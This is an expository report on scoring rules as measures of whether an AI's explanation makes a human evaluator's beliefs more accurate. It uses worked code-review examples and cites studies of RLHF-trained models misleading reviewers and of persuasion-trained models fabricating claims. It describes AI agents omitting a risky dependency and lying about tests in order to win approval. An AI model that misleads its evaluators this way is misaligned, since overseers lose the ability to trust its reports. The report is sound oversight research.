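# Scoring rules as measures of whether an AI made its evaluator more accurate

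## Why measure whether an AI made its evaluator more accurate

A scoring rule is a formula that uses a person's confidence in a claim and whether the claim was true to calculate how far off that confidence was. Forecasters use scoring rules to grade predictions. The rules may also be useful in artificial intelligence, where people (and sometimes other AI models) judge the work of AI systems. An AI system's explanation of its work can change the judge's mind about that work. Scoring the judge's beliefs with and without the explanation shows whether it made them more accurate.

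The evaluator (many papers write "judge") is the person or model whose judgment counts as feedback. Evaluators matter most in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict the ratings, and then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that RLHF depends on a human's ability to tell whether an output is correct or valuable, and that this ability becomes inadequate once the AI does work that the human could not do. A programmer who approves or rejects an AI's code faces the same limit, even if nobody uses her verdict for training.

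### Two ways to a better rating

An AI's ratings can go up because its work improved or because the evaluator now thinks better of the same work. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes treats the difficulty of training a system to explain correctly rather than to persuade as a special case of the general problem of aligning AI with what people want. She argues that naive customer feedback will tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

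Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to observe the two routes separately in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the programming half of their study, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot, people had mostly tried two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two easiest tests. Training raised the students' approval rate by 14.3 percentage points but barely changed the share of correct programs. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the students accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. When the researchers trained the model on actual correctness instead, its remaining errors misled people far less often.

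*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR blog post, raises a serious objection to these figures. It found that the study's code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems partway through the text. In the other half of the study, where the model answered questions about a story, the code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer held enough information to settle the answer, and the reward model never saw the story at all. When one of the question-answering settings was repaired and run with a newer base model, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. The post did not repeat the human trials or retrain on the programming task, and it accepts that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

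So the size of the effect in Wen and colleagues' study is doubtful, but the two results still help show how a model can gain approval. A model that cannot see the story cannot gain approval by being right more often, so it can only gain it by sounding right. With the story restored, the model learned to be right more often. The contrast is not clean, though, because the newer model mostly failed to learn when the truncation was put back. Either way, the developers could have learned very little from the approval rate alone about whether the model was getting better at being right or only at sounding right.

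### Why evaluators want some of the influence

People who review AI-written code do not seem to want one possible remedy, which is to show evaluators the work but no messages from the system that made it. Software teams submit changes as pull requests, which a colleague must approve before the code is merged. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey of reviewers' willingness to accept a change without further explanation once it had passed all automated checks. For all eight types of change covered, more respondents were less willing when an AI had written the code than were more willing. For refactors, which reorganize code and should leave its behavior alone, 146 were less willing and 21 were more willing. Passing the checks was not enough for these reviewers, although the gap overstates the effect of AI authorship because the question about AI code always came second and asked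 specifically about explanation from a human.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human and AI changes. For AI changes, 55.2% said their own reasoning through the critical cases was sufficient evidence for approval, against 28.5% for human ones. If they were still uncertain at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI change and 19.4% a human one. A good explanation helps reviewers reason through the critical cases by pointing them to the line that failed and giving a reason for the failure that they can check.

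The same few paragraphs of text can also mislead her. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the descriptions coding agents attach to their changes sometimes understate the scope of the change or describe edits that the code does not contain, even when the code is acceptable. Only 1.7% of the pull requests were badly inconsistent in this way, but a reviewer who has not yet read the code cannot tell whether hers is one of them. A description that hides a bug can raise her confidence as much as one that explains a bug.

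### A code change, before and after the explanation

Suppose a company's invoicing service rounds some currency amounts wrongly. An AI coding agent writes a change to correct the rounding, and an evaluator has to decide whether to deploy it. She reads the code and forms a first opinion. Then she reads the agent's explanation. The agent describes the bug and the new tests correctly and says the change is self-contained. It doesn't mention a nightly reconciliation job in another service that relies on the old rounding. That job would fail if the change were deployed, so the change is not safe to deploy.

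Her opinion has several parts, and each part comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). These are hers:

| Proposition | Credence before the explanation | Credence after | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change is safe to deploy | 0.6 | 0.8 | false |
| It corrects the reported rounding error | 0.7 | 0.9 | true |
| The new tests run the corrected code | 0.5 | 0.8 | true |
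| No other service depends on the old rounding | 0.6 | 0.7 | false |

Philosophers who study the value of beliefs have a standard way to judge credences like these, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls gradational accuracy. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the ideal, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one.

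Researchers have to ask real evaluators for such a table, and asking carelessly can distort the answers. Wen and colleagues had programming students state their confidence in steps of 25%. They paid $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75%, $2 for "unsure", $2 for a wrong one at 75% and $1 for a wrong one at full confidence. A student who thinks her verdict is 55% likely to be right expects $5.40 if she claims certainty, $3.10 if she claims 75% and $2 if she admits she is unsure, so the scheme rewards her for exaggerating. Wen and colleagues noted this problem and warned against reading the answers as probabilities.

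### The proposal

This report examines the proposal that an AI's influence on its evaluator counts in the AI's favor if it moves the evaluator's credences toward the truth. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) proposes something similar, with experiments on whether people get better or worse at answering questions about a topic after talking with an AI about related topics. If they get systematically worse, the AI may be systematically misleading them.

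To make the idea measurable, let a loss be a number that a scoring rule assigns to a credence once the true answer is known, with lower losses for credences nearer the truth. Then

$$\text{accuracy gain} = \text{loss before the influence} - \text{loss after it}.$$

The gain is positive if the evaluator ended up closer to the truth and negative if she ended up further away. In the rounding example, the agent's explanation produced a positive gain on the second and third propositions but a negative gain on the first, which decides whether the change is released.

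Measuring only how far a belief moves doesn't show whether it became more accurate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures whether a participant's initial view grew stronger or flipped, and compares people who talked to a model with people who read a static card. Those metrics suit a test of how strongly a model can sway people, but they would treat the evaluator's rise from 0.7 to 0.9 on a true claim and her rise from 0.6 to 0.8 on a false one as the same kind of change. Rewarding a model only for moving beliefs can also lead it to fabricate claims. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), models trained this way went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps, when they faced stubborn receivers on a test set named for the Old Bailey, London's criminal court.

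Movement has one practical advantage. As Forethought states, it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. The second measurement requires settling five questions that the phrase "closer to the truth" leaves open.

1. The rule is the formula that turns each credence and the true answer into a loss.
2. The scored set is the list of propositions that count, which could be "safe to deploy" alone, all four rows of the table, or a much longer list.
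3. The weights fix how much each proposition contributes to the total, since a mistake about the reconciliation job may cost the company far more than a mistake about the tests.
4. The baseline is the condition with which the evaluator's final accuracy is compared, such as her own opinion a minute earlier or the opinion of a colleague who read the code without any explanation.
5. The source of true answers is whatever settles, after the fact or by some independent check, which propositions were true.

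### Where all the rules agree

The scoring rule looks like the most technical of these five choices and the most likely to cause trouble, but in the simplest case any reasonable rule gives a gain with the same sign. Suppose the evaluator judges a single yes-or-no proposition on a single occasion, with the baseline and the true answer fixed. Her credence can only rise, fall or stay the same. If the proposition is true, a rise moves her toward the truth and a fall moves her away from it. Any rule that always gives a lower loss to the credence nearer the truth will therefore show a positive gain when she moved toward the truth and a negative gain when she moved away.

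This property is called strict truth-directedness. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein, in *Strict Propriety is Weak*, call it "non-negotiable" for a measure of accuracy. Most users of scoring rules already insist on strict propriety, which means that a person always expects a lower loss from reporting her own credence than from reporting any other. Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that every strictly proper rule is truth-directed, and *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) includes a version of the proof.

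The argument is short enough to give here in one form. Let a credence rise from $x$ to $y$. Write $g$ for the amount by which the rise lowers the loss if the proposition is true, and $h$ for the amount by which it raises the loss if the proposition is false. Someone whose credence is $x$ must expect to do worse at $y$, so

$$x\,g < (1-x)\,h.$$

Someone whose credence is $y$ must expect to do worse at $x$, so

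$$(1-y)\,h < y\,g.$$

Multiplying the first line by $(1-y)$ and the second by $(1-x)$, then combining them, eliminates $h$ and leaves $(y-x)\,g > 0$. Since $y$ is larger than $x$, $g$ is positive, which means that a higher credence in a truth always gives a lower loss. Eliminating $g$ instead shows that $h$ is also positive.

These rules agree on the direction of a change in accuracy but may disagree on its size. For example, they all count the evaluator's move from 0.6 to 0.8 on "safe to deploy" as a loss, but the amount may differ from rule to rule. The amount hardly matters for one proposition. But the four rows of the table contain two gains and two losses, so whether they add up to a gain or a loss can depend on how the rule weights each change. The same problem arises with averages over many reviews. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) similarly notes that when none of the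 competing forecast systems is perfect, even strictly proper rules may rank two of them differently.

When a question has three or more possible answers, two scoring rules can give opposite results even on a single occasion. Suppose the evaluator asks what the change will break, and the candidates are nothing, the reconciliation job, or the invoices that customers see. Her credences are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before the explanation, and 0.65, 0.35 and 0 afterwards. The true answer is the reconciliation job. Her credence in it has risen, but her credence in "nothing", which is wrong, has risen by more. Her score will improve under a rule that depends only on her credence in the true answer, but it can get worse under a rule that also penalizes concentrating credence on one wrong answer.

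## Scoring one change of belief: Brier, logarithmic and linear rules

Four scoring rules dominate the discussion of how to measure the accuracy of a credence. Let $p$ be the credence that the evaluator gives to the truth, so that a credence of 0.9 in a true claim and a credence of 0.1 in a false one both mean $p = 0.9$. The losses are then

$$\text{Brier: } (1-p)^2 \qquad \text{logarithmic: } -\ln p$$

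$$\text{spherical: } 1-\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}} \qquad \text{linear: } 1-p$$

The linear rule, which many papers call the absolute-value score, scores a credence by its distance from the truth. Under the spherical rule, the pair $(p, 1-p)$ is an arrow on a plane, and the loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the arrow for certainty in the truth.

| Credence in a true proposition | Brier | Logarithmic | Spherical | Linear |
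|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.960 | 3.912 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 0.1 | 0.810 | 2.303 | 0.890 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.293 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.300 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0.006 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns have different units, so a loss of 0.69 in one is not worse than a loss of 0.25 in another. Doubling every logarithmic loss, for example, would not change any of that rule's verdicts. The useful comparison is between steps within a column. Under the linear rule, every step of 0.1 in credence changes the loss by the same amount. Under the Brier rule, a step changes the loss more the further the credence is from the truth. The spherical loss is steepest at a credence of about 0.35, and the logarithmic loss grows without limit as the credence in the truth approaches zero.

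This spacing affects whether the agent's explanation counts as an accuracy gain in the rounding example. If the evaluator's four credences count equally, the explanation lowers her total linear loss from 2.0 to 1.8, but it raises her Brier loss from 1.06 to 1.18, her logarithmic loss from 2.88 to 3.14 and her spherical loss from 1.26 to 1.40. The linear rule only adds up distances, and she moved a total of 0.5 toward the truth on two propositions and 0.3 away from it on the other two. The Brier rule heavily penalizes becoming surer of a falsehood that she already leaned toward. Her move from 0.6 to 0.8 on "safe to deploy" adds 0.28 to her loss, while her move from 0.7 to 0.9 on the rounding fix subtracts only 0.08.

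### Strict propriety and the failure of the linear rule

The linear verdict looks wrong here, and there is a general reason to distrust it. The linear rule is not strictly proper, so a person can expect a lower loss from a credence that she does not hold. This cannot happen under the Brier rule. Suppose that her credence in a claim is $p$, and let her work out the expected loss of some other credence $q$ by her own lights:

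$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $q$. The second is zero when $q=p$ and positive everywhere else, which completes the proof. For the logarithmic rule, the expected loss $-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q)$ is smallest where $p/q=(1-p)/(1-q)$, which holds only at $q=p$. The spherical rule is also strictly proper.

Under the linear rule the expected loss is

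$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q = p+(1-2p)\,q,$$

which is a straight line in $q$. If $p$ is above one half the line slopes downward, so its lowest point is at $q=1$. Someone who is 70% confident expects a loss of 0.42 if she stays where she is and 0.30 if she becomes certain.

The same algebra holds if $p$ is a frequency, which is how the problem would appear in a test of an AI. Suppose an evaluator holds ten claims at 0.7 each, and seven of the ten are true. An AI then persuades her to be certain of all ten by sounding confident, without telling her anything about which seven are true. Her average linear loss falls from 0.42 to 0.30, so a researcher using the linear rule would credit the AI with a substantial accuracy gain when it had made her overconfident. Her average Brier loss rises from 0.21 to 0.30 and her spherical loss from 0.24 to 0.30. Her logarithmic loss becomes infinite, because she is now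 certain of three falsehoods.

Joyce gives a starker version with a die in *Accuracy and Coherence*. Someone who believes that the die is fair gives credence 5/6 to each of the six claims "face 1 will not come up", "face 2 will not come up", and so on. Her total linear loss is 10/6 however the die lands. If she were certain of all six claims, which cannot all be true, her loss would be only 1. The linear rule has still had serious defenders, including, according to Joyce, Patrick Maher and Paul Horwich.

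Strict propriety is easy to lose by accident. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) points out that straight-line distance is improper even though it is only the square root of a sum of squared errors. A person with credence 0.9 in a claim and 0.1 in its negation expects a distance of about 0.25 from the truth, but only about 0.14 if she becomes certain of the claim. Researchers who take the square root of each person's Brier score, perhaps to get more familiar units, bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

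Joyce shows that a rule can keep the linear loss for true claims and still be strictly proper if its loss for false claims is steeper. Apart from a constant, the loss for a credence of $x$ in a false claim must then be $-\ln(1-x)-x$, which is 0.50 at a credence of 0.7 and 3.6 at 0.99. However, this rule treats a claim and its negation differently, so the evaluator's score would depend on whether the researcher had asked about "safe to deploy" or "unsafe to deploy".

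Outside philosophy, the case for strict propriety is mostly practical. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, argue that only proper scores evaluate probability forecasts in an internally consistent way. Williams and Pettigrew, in *Accuracy and Calibration*, add that an improper rule generally distorts what forecasters report when someone grades their track record. The payments to the programming students in Wen and colleagues' study created this distortion.

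### A linear measure of what testimony is worth

The idea of crediting a speaker with the change in a listener's accuracy predates its application to AI, and its best-known form in philosophy uses the linear rule. In *Knowledge in a Social World* (1999), the epistemologist Alvin Goldman proposed judging social practices by their "veritistic value", meaning their contribution to true belief. If it is going to rain and Mary has a credence of 0.8 that it will, her belief has a value of 0.8. A practice such as asking a friend earns credit if it raises that value and negative credit if it lowers it. Since the value is the credence in the truth, a gain in veritistic value is an accuracy gain under the linear rule.

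*Goldman on Probabilistic Inference* (2002) discusses Goldman's main result, that a reasoner who has accurate estimates of how reliable new evidence is, and who conditionalizes on it (updates by Bayes's rule), is objectively likely to end up closer to the truth. For example, suppose an evaluator has a credence of 0.5 that a code change is safe. She consults a tool that she knows is right 80% of the time, on safe and unsafe changes alike. Her credence in the truth rises to 0.8 if the tool is right and falls to 0.2 if it is wrong, so on average it rises from 0.5 to $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$.

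But suppose she treats the tool as infallible. Her credence in the truth is then 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.8. By Goldman's measure, she gains more from trusting the tool too much than from trusting it correctly. The Brier rule reverses this ranking, because her average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.16 with the right amount of trust and only to 0.20 with blind trust. So Goldman's result about careful reasoners can be correct even though careless reasoners score highest on his measure. Michael DePaul complained that the measure favors extreme beliefs and called the outcome "epistemic swashbuckling". His complaint doesn't rule out crediting a speaker for a listener's accuracy, provided that a strictly proper rule replaces the linear one.

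### Does caring about accuracy rule out improper rules?

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard argue in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules* that someone can care about accuracy without having to use a strictly proper rule. They begin with school tests. A test encourages guessing if wrong answers and blanks both score zero, and discourages it if wrong answers lose points. Both kinds of test reward accuracy, so teachers choose between them by what else they want to encourage. A medical school, for example, may want its students to be cautious.

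Daoust and Côté-Bouchard offer two rules for credences that differ from Brier's only in the exponent. A "liberal" rule raises the distance from the truth to the power 1.5, and a "conservative" rule raises it to the power 3. Both are truth-directed and give the best score to someone who knows everything, but neither is strictly proper. For a claim that is 70% likely to be true, expected loss is lowest at a credence of about 0.84 under the liberal rule and about 0.60 under the conservative one. They suggest that perhaps stockbrokers may take risks with their beliefs and engineers may be cautious with theirs.

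The usual reply is that a rational person should be "immodest", that is, she should expect her own credences to be more accurate than any alternative. Joyce argues that without this her beliefs undermine themselves. If she is 0.7 confident but expects 0.84 to be more accurate, her own beliefs give her a reason not to rely on them. And some intermediate credences, such as 5/6 for the die, are clearly rational, so a measure that makes them self-undermining must be a bad one. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard answer that self-trust and coherence are values separate from accuracy. Someone who cares only about accuracy has to show that they serve it, but Joyce's argument presents them as requirements of rationality in their own right.

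A different reply starts from Frank Ramsey's 1926 remark that if a man is always going to think in the same way about all yellow toadstools, his best degree of belief that one is unwholesome is the proportion that are unwholesome. Williams and Pettigrew (2023), in *Consequences of Calibration*, turn this into a test for scoring rules. A rule passes if, for any list of claims, the single credence that scores best when given to every claim is the fraction of them that are true. For the ten claims above, that fraction is 0.7, but the linear rule scores a credence of 1 best, so it fails. Williams and Pettigrew prove that a continuous rule that adds up the losses on separate claims passes this test exactly when it is strictly proper.

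To prove this, suppose $k$ of $m$ claims are true. Giving them all the credence $q$ produces a total loss of $k$ times the loss for a truth plus $m-k$ times the loss for a falsehood. Dividing by $m$ gives the loss that someone with credence $k/m$ expects from $q$. So the test at $k/m$ and strict propriety at $k/m$ are the same condition, and continuity extends it from fractions to all other credences.

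Daoust and Côté-Bouchard objected to an earlier argument of Pettigrew's that matching frequencies is also a value separate from accuracy. In their example, one of two toadstools is wholesome. Bonnie gives each a credence of 0.5, which matches the frequency. Clyde gives 0.9 to the wholesome one and 0.2 to the other, which doesn't match, but he is much more accurate. Levinstein makes a similar complaint about the earlier argument in another paper. Williams and Pettigrew's test avoids the example because it doesn't compare Bonnie with Clyde. It only ranks 0.5 for both toadstools above 0.6 for both or 0.7 for both. Williams and Pettigrew also suggest that matching frequencies is itself a form of accuracy. If every claim is in a group of its own, the frequency of truth in each group is 1 or 0, so matching it means being right about everything.

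Still, a defender of the linear rule could reject the test. By accuracy she meant only total distance from the truth, and by that measure seven truths and three falsehoods, all held with certainty, are closer. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard therefore seem right that closeness to the truth alone does not favor the strictly proper rules.

This matters less for measuring an AI's influence than for the theory of epistemic value. Besides closeness to the truth, the researcher who runs such a test wants to avoid giving credit for changes in confidence that carry no information. The liberal rule would credit an AI for persuading the evaluator to raise her credence from 0.7 to 0.84 on all ten claims, and the conservative rule would credit it for persuading her to lower it to 0.60. A cautious engineer who wants to avoid bad deployments can demand a higher credence before she deploys, rather than believe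 anything less strongly than her evidence supports.

### Two proper rules that disagree

Strict propriety removes the linear rule but leaves infinitely many others, and these can give opposite verdicts on the same persuasion. Consider a second evaluator of the rounding change, who starts with different opinions. Before the agent's explanation he has a credence of 0.5 that the change corrects the reported error. He has a credence of only 0.10 that another service depends on the old rounding. Both are true. The explanation, which describes the fix well and says that the change is self-contained, has these effects:

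| True proposition | Before | After | Brier gain | Logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change corrects the reported error | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.24 | +0.59 |
| Another service depends on the old rounding | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.15 | −1.61 |
| Total | | | +0.09 | −1.02 |

By the Brier rule the explanation made him more accurate overall. By the logarithmic rule it made him much less accurate.

The two rules disagree because they treat credences near zero differently. A Brier loss can never exceed 1. His credence of 0.10 in the dependency already gave a loss of 0.81, so lowering it to zero would have added only 0.19. That is less than the 0.24 he gained on the fix, so the Brier verdict would have stayed positive however much further the agent misled him about the dependency. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, and its change depends on the ratio of the new credence to the old. Dividing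 a credence in a truth by five adds 1.61 to the loss, whether the credence goes from 0.5 to 0.1, from 0.10 to 0.02 or from 0.02 to 0.004. In this example, the logarithmic verdict turns negative once the credence in the dependency drops below about 0.056.

Concern about persuasion is a good reason to take ratios seriously, because an AI that makes its listener nearly certain of a falsehood also makes him harder to correct. A listener with a credence of 0.10 in a true claim needs evidence nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to reach even odds. At 0.02, he needs evidence 49 times as likely. Moving him from 0.99 to 0.9999 in a false claim adds only about 0.02 to his Brier loss, but 4.6 to his logarithmic loss. On the other hand, if he would deploy the change at either credence, the drop from 0.10 to 0.02 may do no further damage today, and a logarithmic penalty more than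 twice as large as the reward for his improvement on the fix then looks hard to justify. Whether it is justified depends on what he has to decide, which is a question of weighting.

Because logarithmic loss has no ceiling, one participant who says "100%" and is wrong makes the whole group's average loss infinite. The problem is worse if the score is also an AI's training reward. A researcher can avoid this by setting a floor and treating any lower credence in the truth as if it were at the floor. But the choice of floor can then determine whether the total is positive or negative. In the example, the total is −1.02 with a floor of 0.01, −0.11 with a floor of 0.05, and +0.59 with a floor of 0.1. A floor also means the rule is no longer strictly proper for people whose credences are very close to 0 or 1. With a floor of 0.01, someone who is 99.9% sure of a claim does best to report 100%, because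 the loss is the same if the claim is false and slightly smaller if it is true.

The logarithmic rule is the outlier here, but the other rules also differ from one another. The spherical rule shows a gain of 0.20 in the same example, about twice the Brier gain, even though both rules use a scale from 0 to 1. With other numbers, the Brier and spherical rules can rank forecasters differently. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard compare two weather channels that make predictions about three events, all of which happen. The cautious channel gives the events probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the bold one gives 1, 1 and 0.1. The cautious channel has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.77 against 0.81, but Daoust and Côté-Bouchard would rather watch the bold one, and they count this as evidence against some strictly proper rules. The spherical rule is also strictly proper, yet it favours the bold channel,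 with a loss of 0.89 against 0.91 for the cautious one. Their intuition therefore conflicts with the Brier rule but is compatible with strict propriety.

### Calibration and resolution

With enough claims, researchers can learn more about how the AI helped than a single accuracy gain shows by splitting the average Brier score into parts, including calibration and resolution. An evaluator is well calibrated if her credences match how often the claims are true, so that about 70% of the claims she holds at 0.7 are true. Resolution is her ability to separate claims that are likely to be true from claims that are not. Williams and Pettigrew credit DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) with showing that every continuous, additive, strictly proper measure splits into a calibration part and a remainder.

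For the Brier rule the split looks like this. Suppose the evaluator judges $N$ claims and gives the credence $f_k$ to $n_k$ of them. Let $o_k$ be the fraction of those $n_k$ claims that are true, and $\bar{o}$ the fraction of all $N$ that are true. Then

$$\text{average Brier loss}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k-o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\bar{o}(1-\bar{o}).$$

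The last term depends only on the claims, so an AI cannot change it by changing what the evaluator believes. An AI can help by lowering her calibration error or raising her resolution.

An evaluator might judge 100 code changes, of which 60 are safe, in any of four ways. In the third and fourth, she has sorted the changes into two halves of 50, with 45 safe changes in one half and 15 in the other.

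| Credences that each change is safe | Calibration error | Resolution | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 for all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 for the better half, 0.3 for the worse | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 1 for the better half, 0 for the worse | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

If she begins at 0.9 for every change and an AI tells her that four in ten turn out to be unsafe, she may move to 0.6 for every change, a gain of 0.09. If she begins at 0.6 for every change and an AI's explanations enable her to sort the changes into the two halves, with the right confidence in each, her gain is also 0.09. The first AI gave her one statistic about the whole batch, so she still can't tell a safe change from an unsafe one. A reviewer needs an explanation of code to give her information about particular changes, as the second AI's explanations did.

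The AI in the last row is both informative and overconfident. It helps the evaluator sort the changes just as well, so if she began at 0.6 for every change, it still lowers her Brier loss by 0.04, but being too sure loses her more than half of the benefit. This is fairly easy to correct, because someone who knows her record can tell her to read her "certain" as 0.9 and her "impossible" as 0.3, which brings the loss back to 0.15. No such translation can help an evaluator who says 0.6 about everything, because she gives every change the same answer. In the earlier ten-claim example, where an AI's confident tone moved the evaluator from 0.7 to certainty, resolution was zero throughout and the entire 0.09 rise in Brier loss was calibration error.

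Calibration alone should not be the goal. Joyce observed that anyone can be perfectly calibrated by assigning 0.5 to both a claim and its negation, since exactly one of them is true. An AI that made evaluators assign 0.5 to every claim could make them perfectly calibrated on a balanced set of questions and still be useless. *Calibration is sometimes sufficient for trusting predictions* (2024) also finds problems with making calibration the goal when human experts use a model's predictions to make decisions.

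The split needs many claims at each credence, so it doesn't help to score a single change of belief about one claim. If an evaluator gives every claim a slightly different credence, each claim forms its own group with a frequency of 0 or 1, and the whole Brier loss counts as calibration error. Researchers avoid this by grouping similar credences, such as everything from 0.65 to 0.75, but then the split is only approximate and the result depends on where they set the boundaries between groups.

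### Why philosophers disagree about a single correct rule

Some philosophers have tried to go beyond strict propriety and prove that one rule is correct. Pettigrew (2022) writes in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* that accuracy arguments for the main principles of Bayesian reasoning differ mostly in the conditions they place on measures of inaccuracy. The attempts to single out one rule also differ mostly in their conditions, and each has faced the question of what justifies them.

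The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* reviews two arguments for the Brier score. Both rely on a premise that already contains most of the conclusion. Leitgeb and Pettigrew assumed that inaccuracy depends on straight-line distance from the truth, which, with some further conditions, leaves only the Brier score. But they gave no reason to prefer straight-line distance to the distance a taxi drives on a street grid, and with the taxi's distance the same argument leads to the linear rule. D'Agostino and Sinigaglia assumed that inaccuracy depends on differences between credences and the truth. The encyclopedia's objection is that it could depend on ratios instead, which would admit a logarithmic measure.

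Levinstein divides the remaining positions into two. Objectivists believe that one rule is right for everybody, and they usually choose Brier's. Subjectivists believe that a scoring rule expresses a person's own epistemic values, as preferences express practical values. Levinstein holds that the right rule depends on the decisions a person expects to face, so any proper rule could be correct in some situation. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard reply that some truths don't bear on any decision.

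Other arguments rest on examples. Douven, in *Scoring in Context*, describes colleagues guessing which of three candidates will win an election. David gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, Frank gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the third candidate wins. The Brier rule sums the squared errors over all three candidates, so Frank's loss is 0.54 and David's is 0.62. David's is higher because he concentrated his mistaken credence on one loser. Under the logarithmic rule they tie, since both gave the winner 0.4. Supporters of the logarithmic rule see no reason to care how someone divides her credence among false answers. Reinhard Selten preferred the Brier rule because he thought the logarithmic rule was too sensitive to small differences in some situations and not sensitive enough in others.

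Douven thinks such examples point to different conclusions because one false answer is sometimes further from the truth than another. If the three options are the grades A, B and C, and the student gets a C, then David's credence of 0.5 in a B was a less serious mistake than the same credence in an A would have been. Neither rule takes this into account. Douven considers rules that do, by giving more weight to errors on answers further from the truth, and proves that all of them are improper. Under one such rule, David could lower his expected loss by shifting credence toward the middle grade without any new evidence, and if he kept doing this he would end up at 0.83 for a B. Douven accepts the impropriety and says that the right rule depends on the purpose of the scoring. An improper rule of this kind would be a poor choice for an evaluator judging whether a bug is harmless, minor or severe,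 because an AI could earn credit just by nudging her toward "minor".

The election example also has a simpler explanation. The logarithmic rule produced a tie because it scored only the credence in the winner. Applying the same formula separately to each of the three claims "this candidate will win", as if each were a yes-or-no question, gives Frank a total loss of 1.63 and David one of 1.71. Frank then does better, as he does under the Brier rule.

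## Which propositions to score

A researcher can make the same explanation pass or fail by choosing which of the evaluator's beliefs to score. These are the accuracy gains in the rounding example for four possible scored sets:

| Scored set | Brier gain | Logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe to deploy" alone | −0.28 | −0.69 |
| The rounding fix and the tests | +0.29 | +0.72 |
| Those two and "no other service depends on the old rounding" | +0.16 | +0.43 |
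| All four | −0.12 | −0.26 |

The Brier and logarithmic rules agree on the sign in every row, so here the sign depends only on which propositions are scored. Strict propriety doesn't help us choose them. Lewis and Fallis's *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* gives the example of a Brier rule that gives full weight to the proposition that squirrels eat nuts and a millionth of that weight to every other proposition. This rule is strictly proper but hopeless as a measure of someone's overall accuracy.

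### What each choice detects and misses

Scoring only the final verdict shows whether the explanation moved the evaluator toward the right decision. This is probably what the company cares about most, and measuring it takes one question. But this method also gives credit when the evaluator is right for the wrong reason. Suppose a different agent tells the evaluator, falsely, that the new tests never run the corrected code. Her credence that the change is safe falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and her credence that the tests run the corrected code falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The lie has a Brier gain of 0.27 if only the verdict is scored, but −0.29 if the scores for both propositions are added.

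Scoring the supporting claims would expose the lie. It would also show the first agent's developers that the agent explains bugs well and is bad at mentioning dependencies, which they could not learn from the verdict. But the scores wouldn't show whether she combined the claims correctly, since she could be right about all of them and still draw the wrong conclusion about deployment. And if the researcher takes the list of claims from the explanation, the list will omit whatever the agent left out.

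A less obvious option is to score the evaluator's beliefs about the agent's own reliability. A good explanation may increase her trust in the agent, which will affect how she reads its later explanations. Suppose eight in ten of its explanations mention everything important. She starts with a credence of 0.8 that any given explanation is complete, then reads one so clear that she raises this to 0.95. Over the next ten explanations, her average Brier loss would be 0.16 at the old credence and 0.18 at the new one. Scores on the other sets of propositions might not reflect this, because the agent may have told her nothing false about the code. However, it takes many explanations to find out how often an agent leaves things out, and an evaluator who knows exactly how reliable the agent is may still have little idea whether this particular change is safe.

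Finally, a researcher can ask the evaluator for her credence in each of several rival explanations, exactly one of which is right. This can show that an AI helped her narrow down the possibilities before she found the answer, but an honest and useful message can also make her score worse.

### Ruling out a false explanation

Suppose a payment test fails after an agent's change. The cause is a timing error in the new code, outdated test data or a faulty test server. The timing error is the actual cause, but the evaluator thinks each of the other two is three times as likely. The agent shows the evaluator logs that rule out the server but don't favor either of the other two causes over the other. She conditionalizes, so her credences in the timing error and the outdated data keep their ratio of one to three.

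| Explanation | Before | After | Brier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing error (true) | 1/7 | 1/4 | +0.172 |
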